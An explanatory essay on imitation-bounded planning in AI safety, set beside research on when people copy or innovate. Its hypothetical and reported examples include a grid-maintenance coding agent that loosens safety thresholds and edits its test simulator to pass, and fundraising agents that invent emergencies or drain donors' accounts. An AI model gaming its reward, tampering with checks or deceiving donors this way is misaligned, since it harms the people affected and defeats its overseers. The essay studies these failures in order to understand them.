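# Imitation-bounded planning as a limit on how goal-directed an agent becomes

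## What it means to bound planning by imitation

Imitation-bounded planning limits what an artificial agent may do in pursuit of a target. The agent still compares plans and looks for one that scores well, but it is either restricted to actions that people would take or penalized for departing from them. The idea comes from AI safety, where researchers worry about systems that pursue a badly specified target too well. Human conduct is flawed but rarely leads to the kind of disaster they fear, so an agent that stays close to it should share some of that safety. Researchers disagree about how much safety the agent gains and how much usefulness it loses.

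### Policies, rewards and distance

In this literature, an agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. People have policies in this sense too, though nobody could write one down. Designers measure departures from a base policy, which is usually either human behavior or a model that has learned to predict it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the standard method for learning such a model, behavior cloning, which fits a policy directly to demonstrations by experts. Designers use demonstrations because showing a robot what to do is sometimes easier and safer than turning our preferences into a mathematical function.

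Most agents also need a score to raise. This score, the proxy reward, only partly matches what the designers want. An action's hidden cost is the harm it does that the proxy reward leaves out. An agent games the reward when it scores high in a way its designers did not want.

To say how far an agent has moved from its base policy, researchers mostly use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each action, take the logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the base policy's probability, then average over the actions the agent itself takes:

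KL = Σ agent(a) × ln[agent(a) / base(a)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose people write an honest appeal letter nine times in ten and an exaggerated one otherwise. An agent that writes each kind half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. One that always exaggerates reaches ln(1/0.1), about 2.30 nats, while one that never does reaches only 0.11. Making a rare action routine therefore adds much more divergence than giving it up. This asymmetry is why Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, regard KL divergence as a safety-conscious measure. If people exaggerated in only one letter in a thousand, an agent that always exaggerated would have a divergence of 6.91 nats, and if they never exaggerated, its divergence would be infinite. A KL budget is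 the most divergence an agent may accumulate over an episode, meaning one complete run at its task.

### Goal-directedness by degrees

Goal-directedness is the degree to which an agent chooses actions for their effect on an outcome, and switches to different actions when those would serve the outcome better. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrates this switching with two tic-tac-toe players. One works out its best move from the rules every turn, and the other looks the move up in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The first player still plays perfectly, but the second now loses to almost anyone.

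Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how goal-directed an agent is on a given task. They take the agent's average score, subtract the average score from random actions, and divide by the gap between that random score and the best the agent could achieve with full use of its abilities. An agent that does no better than chance gets 0, and one that does its best gets 1 even if its best is poor, so the measure separates goal-directedness from capability. Most of the language models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1. Many could estimate the height of a toy block well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower, often because they took too few measurements.

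The number would presumably be 1 for both tic-tac-toe players until the rules changed, so it wouldn't distinguish them before then. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They ask how we would tell an agent directed at one goal from an agent directed at a more finely specified version of it. The problem is awkward here because "raise money" and "raise money the way people do" call for the same behavior until some inhuman method would raise more.

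Shah has argued that an imitator need not have goals at all. A system trained by imitation is an agent, because it observes, acts and gets things done, but its apparent goal belongs to the person it copies. If that person changes aims, a system that keeps learning from them changes too. Where it is unsure what the person would do, it has a reason to look for more evidence before it acquires resources or resists shutdown. Shah accepts, however, that a network that stopped learning after training would probably keep pursuing the old aim. An imitator may also have to do some goal-directed reasoning of its own to predict what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation.

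Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, breaks goal-directed agency into six traits, each of which an agent can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and affects it
- planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism: it ranks those courses by the value of their outcomes
- scale: its choices respond to effects far away and far in the future
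- coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best
- flexibility: it adapts the plan as circumstances change

An imitation bound acts mainly on planning. Ngo's examples of agents that are weak at planning include one with limits on the actions it considers. The bound does not directly reduce the scale of the outcomes the agent weighs or its understanding of its own position.

Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, looks instead at how a goal-directed system might be organized internally. A clean system keeps its goal separate from the machinery that pursues it, so the same machinery could pursue a different goal. A messy one acts on many intertwined local habits and impulses, and its beliefs, desires and skills are hard to tell apart. Carlsmith places people in between, since they can reason through an unfamiliar task but also reach into the cookie jar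 without deciding to. A trader's instincts for the bond market can beat explicit calculation there but fail badly in crypto.

Under this scheme, an imitation-bounded planner combines candidate actions drawn from human behavior, which falls in the messy middle, with a ranking by proxy reward, which is close to pure goal pursuit. Messy goal pursuit isn't necessarily safe, since people are messy and some of them seek power very effectively.

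### Why strong optimization of a proxy is dangerous

Early in training, a higher proxy score tends to go with better work. Later, the score can keep rising without the work improving, which is commonly called *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this to strong optimization, which pushes a policy toward outputs that were scarce in the data behind the score. The score is unreliable for those outputs and starts to depend mostly on superficial signs of quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

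Most known cases are harmless. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this won't last as agents become more capable. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes increase its reward but also raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be far safer because it could hardly get any code change accepted.

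They support the story with a theorem about how much information a proxy must carry about the designers' true preferences for a fully capable maximizer of that proxy to be safe. The minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the proxy must cover. It must cover many because most will turn out to be unreachable. For the coding agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which they relax only to independence between clusters of outcomes. Real preferences are more regular than that, so although the argument explains well how the failure works, it is a poor basis for estimating how likely the failure is.

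Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it evaluates outcomes and deontological if it evaluates the actions themselves. Their example of a deontological objective is training a system to copy human actions. They also prove that limited optimization can help. However few bits the designers can use for the proxy, under a mild condition there is some proxy and some strength of optimization that does better than a harmless starting policy, provided the agent is penalized for moving away from that policy. The proof shows that such a strength exists, but doesn't show how to find it. It also assumes a starting policy chosen without knowledge of the environment, whereas an imitation bound would start from a policy that imitates people.

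Capable systems may also fail less purposefully. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varies randomly between attempts. The effect of model size on the random share varied between experiments. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, though they think this makes research on reward hacking relatively more important. If they are right, fears of a single-minded maximizer are overstated, but a bound on reward gaming would still be useful.

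### One fundraiser, four designs

Suppose a charity puts an agent in charge of its next appeal and uses the money raised as the proxy reward. The table gives invented figures for five plans.

| Plan | How often human fundraisers choose it | Money raised | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to past donors | 60% | $1,000 | none |
| Hold a sponsored run | 30% | $2,000 | none |
| Ask a large employer to match gifts | 9% | $5,000 | none |
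| Invent an emergency | 1% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Drain donors' bank accounts | never | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

A pure imitator picks each plan as often as people do. It raises $1,850 on average, with an average hidden cost of $300 because it lies one time in a hundred, as people do.

A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of human actions, ranked by proxy reward. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on the design, presents it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. With q at one tenth, the agent asks an employer to match gifts nine times in ten and invents an emergency one time in ten. It raises $6,500 on average. The hidden cost rises tenfold to $3,000, the most that Taylor's bound permits at this q, but the charity still ends up much better off than it did with the imitator. With q at one hundredth, the agent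 always invents an emergency, and the charity has a net loss of $10,000.

A third agent may take any action but is penalized $10,000 per nat of KL divergence from human fundraisers. Its best policy invents an emergency about 6 percent of the time, and on average raises about $2,900 with a hidden cost of about $1,800. On these figures, the charity would have done better with the imitator. If the lie had a hidden cost of $20,000, the charity would do slightly better with the penalized agent.

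An unrestricted maximizer drains the bank accounts.

None of the other three agents ever steals, because the human probability of theft in the table is exactly zero. In that sense they all obey a hard bound, which excludes actions people never take. A soft bound only penalizes such actions. The difference starts to matter once the base policy is a model learned from data, since statistical models tend to give almost every action some small probability. If "never" in the table becomes one in a million, the imitator steals once in a million appeals. The quantilizer steals once in a hundred thousand, because it can raise an action's probability at most tenfold. The penalized agent steals nearly every time, because the KL divergence for certain theft is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which gives a penalty of $138,000 against a gain of $1 million. Raising the penalty to $100,000 per nat still leaves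 theft in about 2 percent of appeals, and by then the agent behaves almost exactly like people in every other respect. Replacing the penalty with a KL budget of one nat would allow theft in just under one appeal in ten.

Real AI agents have tried fundraising in the AI Village, a public project that gives them their own computers and an open-ended goal. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that the agents in the first run raised $1,481 for one charity and $503 for another in 30 days, using a donation page, a Twitter account and a press release, as a small charity might. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that a later group of more capable models raised $510. They aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, and Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging platform for agents. Tekofsky attributes the lower total mainly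 to weaker human interest, so the two runs don't test imitation. But they do show that behavior no human fundraiser would produce can simply be pointless. KL divergence measures how unusual an agent's behavior is, and an agent can behave very unusually without optimizing anything well.

Whether an imitation bound is worth having depends on how much it reduces dangerous optimization when the proxy is wrong in ways nobody has listed, and on how much capability it removes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups quantilizers with agents that settle for the first good-enough action, and predicts that such designs would perform significantly worse because they restrict planning everywhere, including where it is harmless. Marklund and colleagues see the same difficulty in any method that keeps an agent near a base policy. Much of the promise of superhuman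 systems lies in tasks like curing cancer, where people have no successful plan for an agent to stay close to.

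## When people copy and when they innovate

An imitation bound makes an agent rely on what people already do, even where it could find something better by itself. People and many other animals face much the same choice between learning by observing others, called *social learning*, and learning by trying things themselves, called *innovation*. Researchers in biology, anthropology and psychology have studied when each works better for about four decades. Most of their models don't distinguish between repeating what someone did (policy imitation) and working out what that person wanted and finding another way to achieve it (goal emulation).

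Copying saves effort and reduces risk. People who learn from their neighbors which mushrooms are safe don't have to risk testing them. But copying adds nothing to what the neighbors know, and it passes on any outdated knowledge.

### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that easy copying need not leave a population any better off. Suppose everyone is either an innovator or a copier for life, and the right behavior is worth 1 and any other 0. An innovator always finds the right behavior but loses 0.4 in finding it, for a net of 0.6. A copier adopts the behavior of a random member of the previous generation and has no such loss. Between generations there is a one in ten chance that the environment changes and makes every existing behavior wrong.

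Let p be the share of copiers and s a copier's average payoff. A copier succeeds if the environment has stayed the same and the person copied was right:

s = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + p × s]

Inside the brackets, 1 − p counts the innovators, who are always right, and p × s counts the copiers who were right. Solving for s gives

s = 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

| Share of copiers | A copier's payoff | An innovator's payoff | Average payoff |
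|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 83% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The first few copiers do very well, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is older and more often wrong. Their payoff falls to 0.6 when five people in six are copying. Nobody then gains by switching, and the average payoff is 0.6, the same as before anyone copied.

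The average payoff would peak at 0.71, with about 56 percent of the population copying. The population can't stay there, because copiers would still get 0.80 compared with 0.60 for innovators, and more people would start copying until that advantage disappeared. Each new copier leaves the next generation with a little less fresh information, and most of the harm falls on other people.

The result also holds in more realistic models, including one where the population has age groups, according to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) simulated 1,000 people in a slowly changing world where innovation sometimes failed. People could learn without penalty from an AI whose knowledge always matched the population's average. Average fitness stayed at 0.58, the same as with innovators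 alone. It also didn't change when copying other people carried a higher penalty or was less reliable than copying the AI.

In Rogers' model, copiers and innovators must have the same payoff at equilibrium, and an innovator's payoff is fixed. So as long as some innovators remain, the average payoff returns to theirs, however easy or accurate copying becomes. Copying can raise the average only by making innovation itself easier or more accurate, which the model rules out. The model also assumes that people copy at random and never check the result.

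Copying can get started only if the cost of innovating exceeds 0.1, the chance that the environment changes, because a lone copier earns 0.9 and an innovator earns 1 minus that cost. Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, reach a related condition in a more detailed model. Copying must either improve on the average behavior or save cost, and the more errors copiers make, the more they have to save.

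Selective copying escapes the paradox. Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed a rule called critical social learning, under which people copy first and innovate only if the copied behavior proves unsatisfactory. Suppose everyone in the example above follows this rule and can check whether a behavior works without lowering their payoff. Everyone ends each generation with the right behavior, so copying succeeds nine times in ten, and the average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.96. A pure copier in this population would average only 0.9 and couldn't spread. But if checking lowered the payoff by more than 0.06, pure copiers would do better than the people who checked, and would start to spread by relying on them to find the right behavior. Collins and colleagues consider a similar remedy for their AI version, in which people consider what the AI is likely to know and how much trying for themselves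 would lower their payoff before choosing between the two.

### A tournament of learning rules

Rogers' model contains only two rules, always copy and always innovate. Rendell and colleagues (2010) compared many more in *Why Copy Others?* by running an open competition with a first prize of €10,000. Each of the 104 entries was a rule for what simulated agents should do in each round. The agents faced a standard learning problem called a multi-armed bandit. This one had 100 arms, each representing a behavior with its own payoff. Most payoffs were small and a few were large, and any of them could change between rounds.

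In each round, an agent could make one of three moves. With Innovate, it learned the payoff of a behavior new to it. With Observe, it learned, with some error, what behavior another agent was using and how much that behavior earned. With Exploit, it used a behavior it already knew, and only this move earned anything. Each agent had a one in fifty chance of dying each round, and agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring that followed the same rule. The entries first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under a range of conditions.

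Entries that did more of their learning by copying tended to score higher, although copying had no obvious advantage. Innovate and Observe, the copying move, each took one round, and only Observe could return the wrong behavior or payoff. In the first stage, agents learned nothing new from 53 percent of Observe moves, mostly because they already knew the behavior they saw. The winner, discountmachine, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by copying. When the organizers rewrote it to learn only by innovation, it finished last among the finalists. When the two versions competed directly, the innovating one could establish itself only if payoffs changed with a probability of at least about 50 percent per round.

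Discountmachine also discounted old information. For a behavior last seen i rounds ago, it calculated

expected payoff = w(1 − c)^i + m[1 − (1 − c)^i]

where w is the remembered payoff, m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviors, and c is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in a given round. If an agent remembers a payoff of 10 from 20 rounds ago, the average is 2 and the chance of change is 5 percent, the behavior is now worth about 4.9. The runner-up used the same formula. Successful entries spent few rounds learning, and concentrated their learning in periods when payoffs had just dropped.

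Rendell and colleagues explain the success of copying by the way demonstrators filter their own behavior. An agent that knows several behaviors uses the best of them, so a copier sees only that one, whereas an innovator gets a behavior at random. The payoffs followed an exponential distribution. If a random behavior has an average payoff of 1, the best of two averages 1.5, the best of five 2.28 and the best of ten 2.93.

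This also explains why copying errors did so little damage. An error gave the agent another behavior at random, which was worth about as much as an innovation. If demonstrators each know five behaviors, a copier who gets the wrong one half the time still averages a payoff of 1.64. The organizers tested their explanation with simulations in which copiers couldn't benefit from the filter, and copying did poorly.

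This only works if demonstrators have tried at least two options. It also matters that no behavior in the bandit had a negative payoff, so even a bad copying error could only waste time.

In another form of Rogers' problem, the better an entry did in the tournament, the worse its agents tended to do in a population where everyone followed the same rule. Discountmachine relied partly on its competitors' discoveries. When every agent used it, payoffs stayed high only if copying errors introduced new behaviors. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a later tournament with a similar bandit. In one version, agents could improve behaviors over time, and the behaviors they had collectively improved favored blind copying.

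### Whom people copy, and when

People are choosier than discountmachine about when to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* reports that researchers have documented at least 26 social learning strategies, which are rules about when to copy and whom. It proposes that simple reward learning could account for many of them. Much of the experimental work concerns four conditions that should, in theory, favor copying: the learner is uncertain, trying things out is hard or risky, other people are doing better, or most of them agree.

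Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, tested all four in four experiments on 255 adults, nearly all students. Every problem had two possible answers. In two of the experiments, participants judged which of two feeding sites held more apples, or whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles. They gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw other people's answers and could change their own. In the other two, they chose between seeing other people's answers for free and studying the problem themselves, which reduced their bonus.

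Less confident participants were more likely to switch to the majority's answer, and switching tended to help them because low confidence was a fair sign that their own answer was wrong. Participants chose to see other people's answers more often when they knew a problem was hard, and when they had to pay 30 percent of the maximum payoff, rather than 10 percent, to play a tone they were judging. They preferred to copy demonstrators with high scores, especially when their own scores were poor, and hardly anyone copied a demonstrator with a low score.

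Agreement among demonstrators increased copying in every experiment that varied it. But participants rarely conformed in the strict sense of following a majority more often than its size alone would predict. They did so only when there were many demonstrators and the participants were unsure of their own answer. With practice, participants relied less on one or three demonstrators but consulted groups of five as often as before.

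People showed similar habits in a much larger experiment with a more open-ended task. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (Yaman, Tian and Lindström, 2025), 1,243 people combined items such as stones and branches to invent new tools, working alone or in groups of six. People looked at others' discoveries more often after a run of failures, and when their score was below the group's average. When they looked, they chose the top scorer more than 60 percent of the time. People in groups also tried a narrower range of combinations than people working alone.

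The experiment also tested the effect of prior knowledge by showing some participants pictures of the items and others abstract symbols that combined by the same rules. People who worked alone with symbols did no better than programs that combined items at random. Those who worked alone with pictures did much better, because they knew what stones and branches are for and skipped combinations that made no sense. So people filter their behavior twice, by not trying most of what they could do and by dropping much of what they have tried.

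Copying the most successful person isn't always best for a group. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 agents searching for good solutions to a shared problem. When the problem had a single peak, so that every improvement led toward the best solution, groups that copied their best member found it fastest. When the problem had many local peaks, those groups soon settled on a mediocre solution. Agents who looked at three others and considered the most common solution among them explored longer and earned the highest payoffs in the end.

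People also can't always tell who is successful. Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*, had 682 people search a virtual field online for a hidden, slowly moving reward zone, in groups of one to six. Players could see where the others went but not whether they were earning anything. Average scores still rose with group size. In simulations, copying random players gave only a small benefit that soon leveled off. Agents improved much more when they inferred that a player who had stopped moving had probably found the reward, and only these agents matched how much people gained from larger groups.

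### Why people copy less than would pay

People copy at sensible moments, but in most experiments they don't copy enough. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* (Cruz y Celis Peniche, 2026) cites a review that counted 45 instances of too little copying across five kinds of task. In an online quiz reported in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, 68 of 225 participants never copied an answer, and only 19 copied on more than half of the 100 questions. Yet when participants could see who was successful or often copied, those who copied more scored higher. In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* (2025), participants gave a peer's estimate an average weight of 0.37, where 0.5 would have meant weighting it equally with their own. They gave it more weight when they were uncertain or the peer was confident.

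People seem able to use social information well, even when they underuse it. Players in *The neural underpinnings of an optimal exploitation of social information under uncertainty* combined two social sources almost perfectly, but relied too heavily on their own information when it was very accurate. One proposed reason is that improving an already good decision brings too little benefit to justify the risk of relying on others. Morgan and colleagues suggest that laboratory problems may be too easy, or that people enjoy trying to solve them on their own. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* offers a social explanation, in which thinking independently can benefit people if others prefer to listen to original opinions and everyone gains from having an audience.

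Distrust is another possible explanation, and Cruz y Celis Peniche tested it on 240 British adults. In a farming game, participants learned how much two crops yielded, either by planting them or by watching other players' harvests. They then chose repeatedly between the crop they thought better and a guaranteed payment. If people consider information from others riskier, those who learned by watching should have taken the guaranteed payment more often. They showed no clear tendency to do so, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Both groups played the same game, whereas in earlier experiments usually only the people who explored for themselves had anything to play. That makes enjoyment a more plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

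It is hard to know how far people's tendency to copy too little extends beyond the laboratory. Cruz y Celis Peniche points out that in everyday life people often copy too much, as when they buy underwear because an athlete advertises it. The rate of copying also differs between cultures, and *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports more copying in China.

In Rogers' model, copying still benefits the individual after it has begun to lower the group's average fitness, so a reluctance to copy would be good for everyone. Economic models predict that people who can watch each other will explore too little, for the same reason. Experiments have given mixed results, according to the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026). If people do innovate more than is good for them individually, records of human behavior contain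 more independent trials than the theory predicts, which makes them more useful to a machine that learns from them.

### Small changes and large leaps

People often copy and innovate within a single piece of work. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) examined 47,967 entries to 19 contests that the software company MathWorks ran over 14 years. Each contest lasted a week and posed a problem too hard to solve exactly in that time, so entries could always be improved. Once an entry was scored, every contestant could see and reuse its code, though the later contests began with a period in which contestants could see only their own.

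Contestants copied heavily. Only 3.8 percent of entries contained at least as much new code as old, and half were almost identical to the entry then in the lead. Miu and colleagues call a small change to the leading entry a tweak and a large departure from it a leap. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among entries that took the lead. A tweak was therefore roughly five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead.

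On average, a successful leap improved the score about 11 times as much as a successful tweak. By these figures, leaps accounted for roughly two-fifths of all the progress at the top, although they made up only about one in 17 of the winning changes. They also produced the worst failures, but a failed entry in these contests wasted only some of its author's time. With so little lost to failure, an attempted leap brought somewhat more progress on average than an attempted tweak, though leaps presumably took longer to write. Leaps would compare much less favorably where a failure could do serious harm, such as causing a blackout.

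Tweaks could still add up to large improvements. The best solution in a contest scored on average 40 times better than the first, and a typical entry combined code that originated in dozens of earlier ones. But the code became less varied as everybody refined the same solution, and Miu and colleagues warn that a population can stay with an inferior approach because it has already put so much work into it.

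An imitation bound would similarly keep an agent's leaps about as rare as they are among people, or at least limit how much more common they could become. This would protect against the worst failures but give up some of the largest advances.

### From human copiers to a machine

A machine that samples human actions benefits from the filtering its demonstrators have already done. Experienced fundraisers have mostly abandoned appeals that didn't work, so even an agent that picks at random among their current habits does better than one that picks at random among all possible plans. This filtering may also remove actions whose harm the proxy reward leaves out. A fundraiser who once invented an emergency and lost the donors' trust has a reason not to do it again, even though the appeal raised plenty of money. This seems to me the best support for imitation bounds from research on social learning.

 

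The filter misses some bad behavior, because people select only on what they notice and care about. A lie that nobody detects can last for years, and so can a practice that harms strangers. It also matters whose actions the machine samples. Agents in the tournament displayed only the best behavior they knew, whereas records of human work include beginners' attempts and failures. Only about 6 percent of the programming entries took the lead. People deal with this by copying those who are successful, and the players in Hawkins and colleagues' experiment managed to do so without seeing anyone's score. A machine loses this advantage if it gives every recorded action equal weight, and if it instead picks out the people with the highest proxy reward, it may copy those who gamed that reward.

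Critical social learning has the same problem. It works in Rogers' model because a copier can see whether a behavior succeeds. If the machine can check success only by the proxy reward, it will treat an honest appeal as a failure because an invented emergency scores higher, and it will innovate in exactly the cases where copying was safer.

The cost of trials may also be very different for a machine. If innovation cost 0.05 in the example instead of 0.4, innovators would earn 0.95 and copying would never spread. A machine that can test thousands of plans in simulation faces a similarly low cost, so it would have little reason of its own to copy people. Its designers would have to impose the bound, which would rule out more discoveries that the machine could have made easily. Outside simulation, a failed experiment on an electricity grid does the same damage whether a person or a machine runs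 it, but the damage may not reduce the machine's reward.

Some good actions are rare among people only because people find them hard to learn. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), participants could learn a task from human or machine demonstrators, but in pilot versions where the best strategy required an exact number of large losses, they struggled to learn it in the time they had. A bound based on human behavior would discourage such a strategy even if it were harmless. Simulations in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) suggest that the best way to copy depends on the learner's capacity, so copying rules that suit people may not suit a machine.

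Machines also make different mistakes from people. A person who miscopies a recipe usually still produces food, because common sense rules out most of the alternatives. Yaman and colleagues' participants could no longer rely on common sense when symbols replaced the pictures. They could still copy a successful combination, but they had little idea what else might work. A machine that has learned which actions people take, but not why those actions are sensible, could make mistakes no person would, and those mistakes could be more harmful than the ones in the tournament.

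Finally, people kept the behaviors that worked in their environment at the time. The copiers in Rogers' model fail whenever the world has changed since the last generation, and a widely used machine may itself cause that change. For example, 9 percent of human appeals ask employers to match gifts, and the request works for them. If thousands of charities deploy an agent that asks in 90 percent of its appeals, employers will receive far more requests than people ever sent, and many will probably stop agreeing.

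## Whether copying people makes an agent pursue goals

If employers stop agreeing to match gifts, a new fundraiser who learned the job by policy imitation keeps asking them to, because a colleague did. One who learned it by goal emulation knows that the colleague wanted money for the charity, and looks for another source, perhaps one that no fundraiser has tried.

The difference matters because an imitation bound applies to actions. A policy imitator stays within what people do and fails when that stops working. A goal emulator can act in ways people don't, even if it learned everything it knows from them, and the better it plans, the further its actions can depart from theirs. If training a system to copy people turns it into a goal emulator, then a base policy built from that system is itself an optimizer, even though it was meant to restrain one.

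### When copying a goal pays

Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2023), in *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms*, added goal emulators to a version of Rogers' model. They give the example of a baker's apprentice who memorizes the master's recipe and will struggle after moving to a higher altitude. An apprentice who knows what kind of loaf the master wanted, and roughly how yeast and heat work, has more to learn but can adjust by baking the loaf hotter or longer.

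The earlier example of Rogers' paradox shows the tradeoff. With a one in ten chance of change between generations, a lone policy imitator among innovators earns 0.9 on average. A lone goal emulator earns 1, minus a deduction for learning what the innovators want and how the world works, however often the world changes. If that deduction is 0.2, the goal emulator earns 0.8 and would do better to copy actions. If the chance of change rises to three in ten, the policy imitator's average drops to 0.7 and goal emulation does better. In Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's simulations of 120 agents, policy imitators almost disappeared from very changeable worlds, but social learning stayed common where the deduction for emulation was small enough, because goal emulators replaced them.

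Goal emulators can still copy the wrong goal. As Roberts-Gaal and Cushman point out, copying someone's goal only ensures that you achieve what that person was achieving. An AI system can also misidentify the goal, because it has to infer it from behavior. If it concludes from watching fundraisers that they want as much money as possible, it adopts the same faulty proxy reward that a careless designer might have written.

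*Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* reports that people who received a rule of thumb from a predecessor produced more varied solutions than people who received a finished solution. Like a goal, a rule of thumb leaves the learner to work out what to do.

### Children who copy too much

People don't always use the efficient method, even when they can see it. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a rod into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then used the rod to pull the reward out through a door in the front.

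Chimpanzees that started with an opaque box copied the useless step of putting a rod into the top hole, where they made a median of 59 percent of their insertions. The figure fell to 6 percent when they moved on to a transparent box and could see the barrier. Children who got the boxes in the same order made 71 percent of their insertions into the top of the opaque box and 80 percent into the top of the transparent one, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room.

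Psychologists call this habit overimitation. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) found it in most of the adults and children they observed at Edinburgh Zoo, none of whom knew they were in an experiment. Researchers have found no evidence of it in other primates, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*.

Horner and Whiten suggest that the children copied the useless step partly because they assumed it was intentional. That is often a sensible assumption. A safety check on an electricity grid may look useless to someone who has never seen the accident it prevents. An agent that keeps only the steps that raise its proxy reward would drop the check. Much of the appeal of an imitation bound is that it makes an agent overimitate, and so keep such steps.

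### A fishing game that separates the two

In most situations, policy imitation and goal emulation lead to the same action, so it is hard to tell which one somebody is using. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025), in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, built a game in which the two strategies lead to different actions. It had three boats and three kinds of fish, and only one kind of fish was worth points at any time. Participants knew how often each boat caught each kind, but they didn't know which kind was worth points, and the valuable kind changed every six or seven turns.

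On about 65 percent of turns, participants watched a virtual mentor who always knew the valuable fish and took the best boat available. On the other turns, they chose a boat themselves. They didn't find out what they had earned until the end of each 17-turn block, so they had to rely on the mentor's choices. Only two of the three boats were available on any turn, so the mentor sometimes had to take the second-best one.

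Each of the eight blocks began with a sequence like this one, with invented names. The red boat catches trout 80 percent of the time and perch otherwise. The green boat catches perch 80 percent of the time and carp otherwise, and the blue boat catches carp 80 percent of the time and trout otherwise. Trout is the valuable fish.

| Turn | Boats available | Choice | Fish the mentor could be after |
|---|---|---|---|
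| 1 | blue, green | mentor takes blue | trout or carp |
| 2 | red, green | mentor takes red | trout |
| 3 | blue, green | mentor takes blue | trout |
| 4 | red, blue | participant chooses | |

On turn 4, a policy imitator takes the blue boat because the mentor took it last and has taken it most often, whereas a goal emulator takes the red one because it has inferred that the mentor wants trout.

Half the blocks were "festival days", on which the valuable fish earned ten times as much. Earlier experiments had found that people learning by themselves put more effort into planning when more was at stake, provided that planning increased their rewards. Levy and colleagues therefore expected that, if goal emulation takes effort, people would do more of it on festival days.

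Three hundred people took part. Levy and colleagues excluded those who performed near chance or repeatedly failed questions about the rules, and lost the data of five more to a server fault, leaving 226. On the test turns, these participants made the goal emulator's choice 62 percent of the time on average.

Levy and colleagues also fitted seven models to all the participants' choices. In the goal emulation model, a player uses the mentor's choices to update the probability that each fish is the valuable one, and then values each boat by

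value(boat) = Σ P(fish is valuable) × P(boat catches that fish)

One imitation model gradually raised the value of boats the mentor took and lowered the value of boats the mentor passed over. The other, one-step imitation, repeated the mentor's last choice, or picked at random if that boat was unavailable. Of the three simple models, goal emulation fitted best and one-step imitation worst, but a mixture of those two fitted best overall. People seem to have emulated goals most of the time and repeated the mentor's last choice when their attention lapsed or the mentor's behavior confused them.

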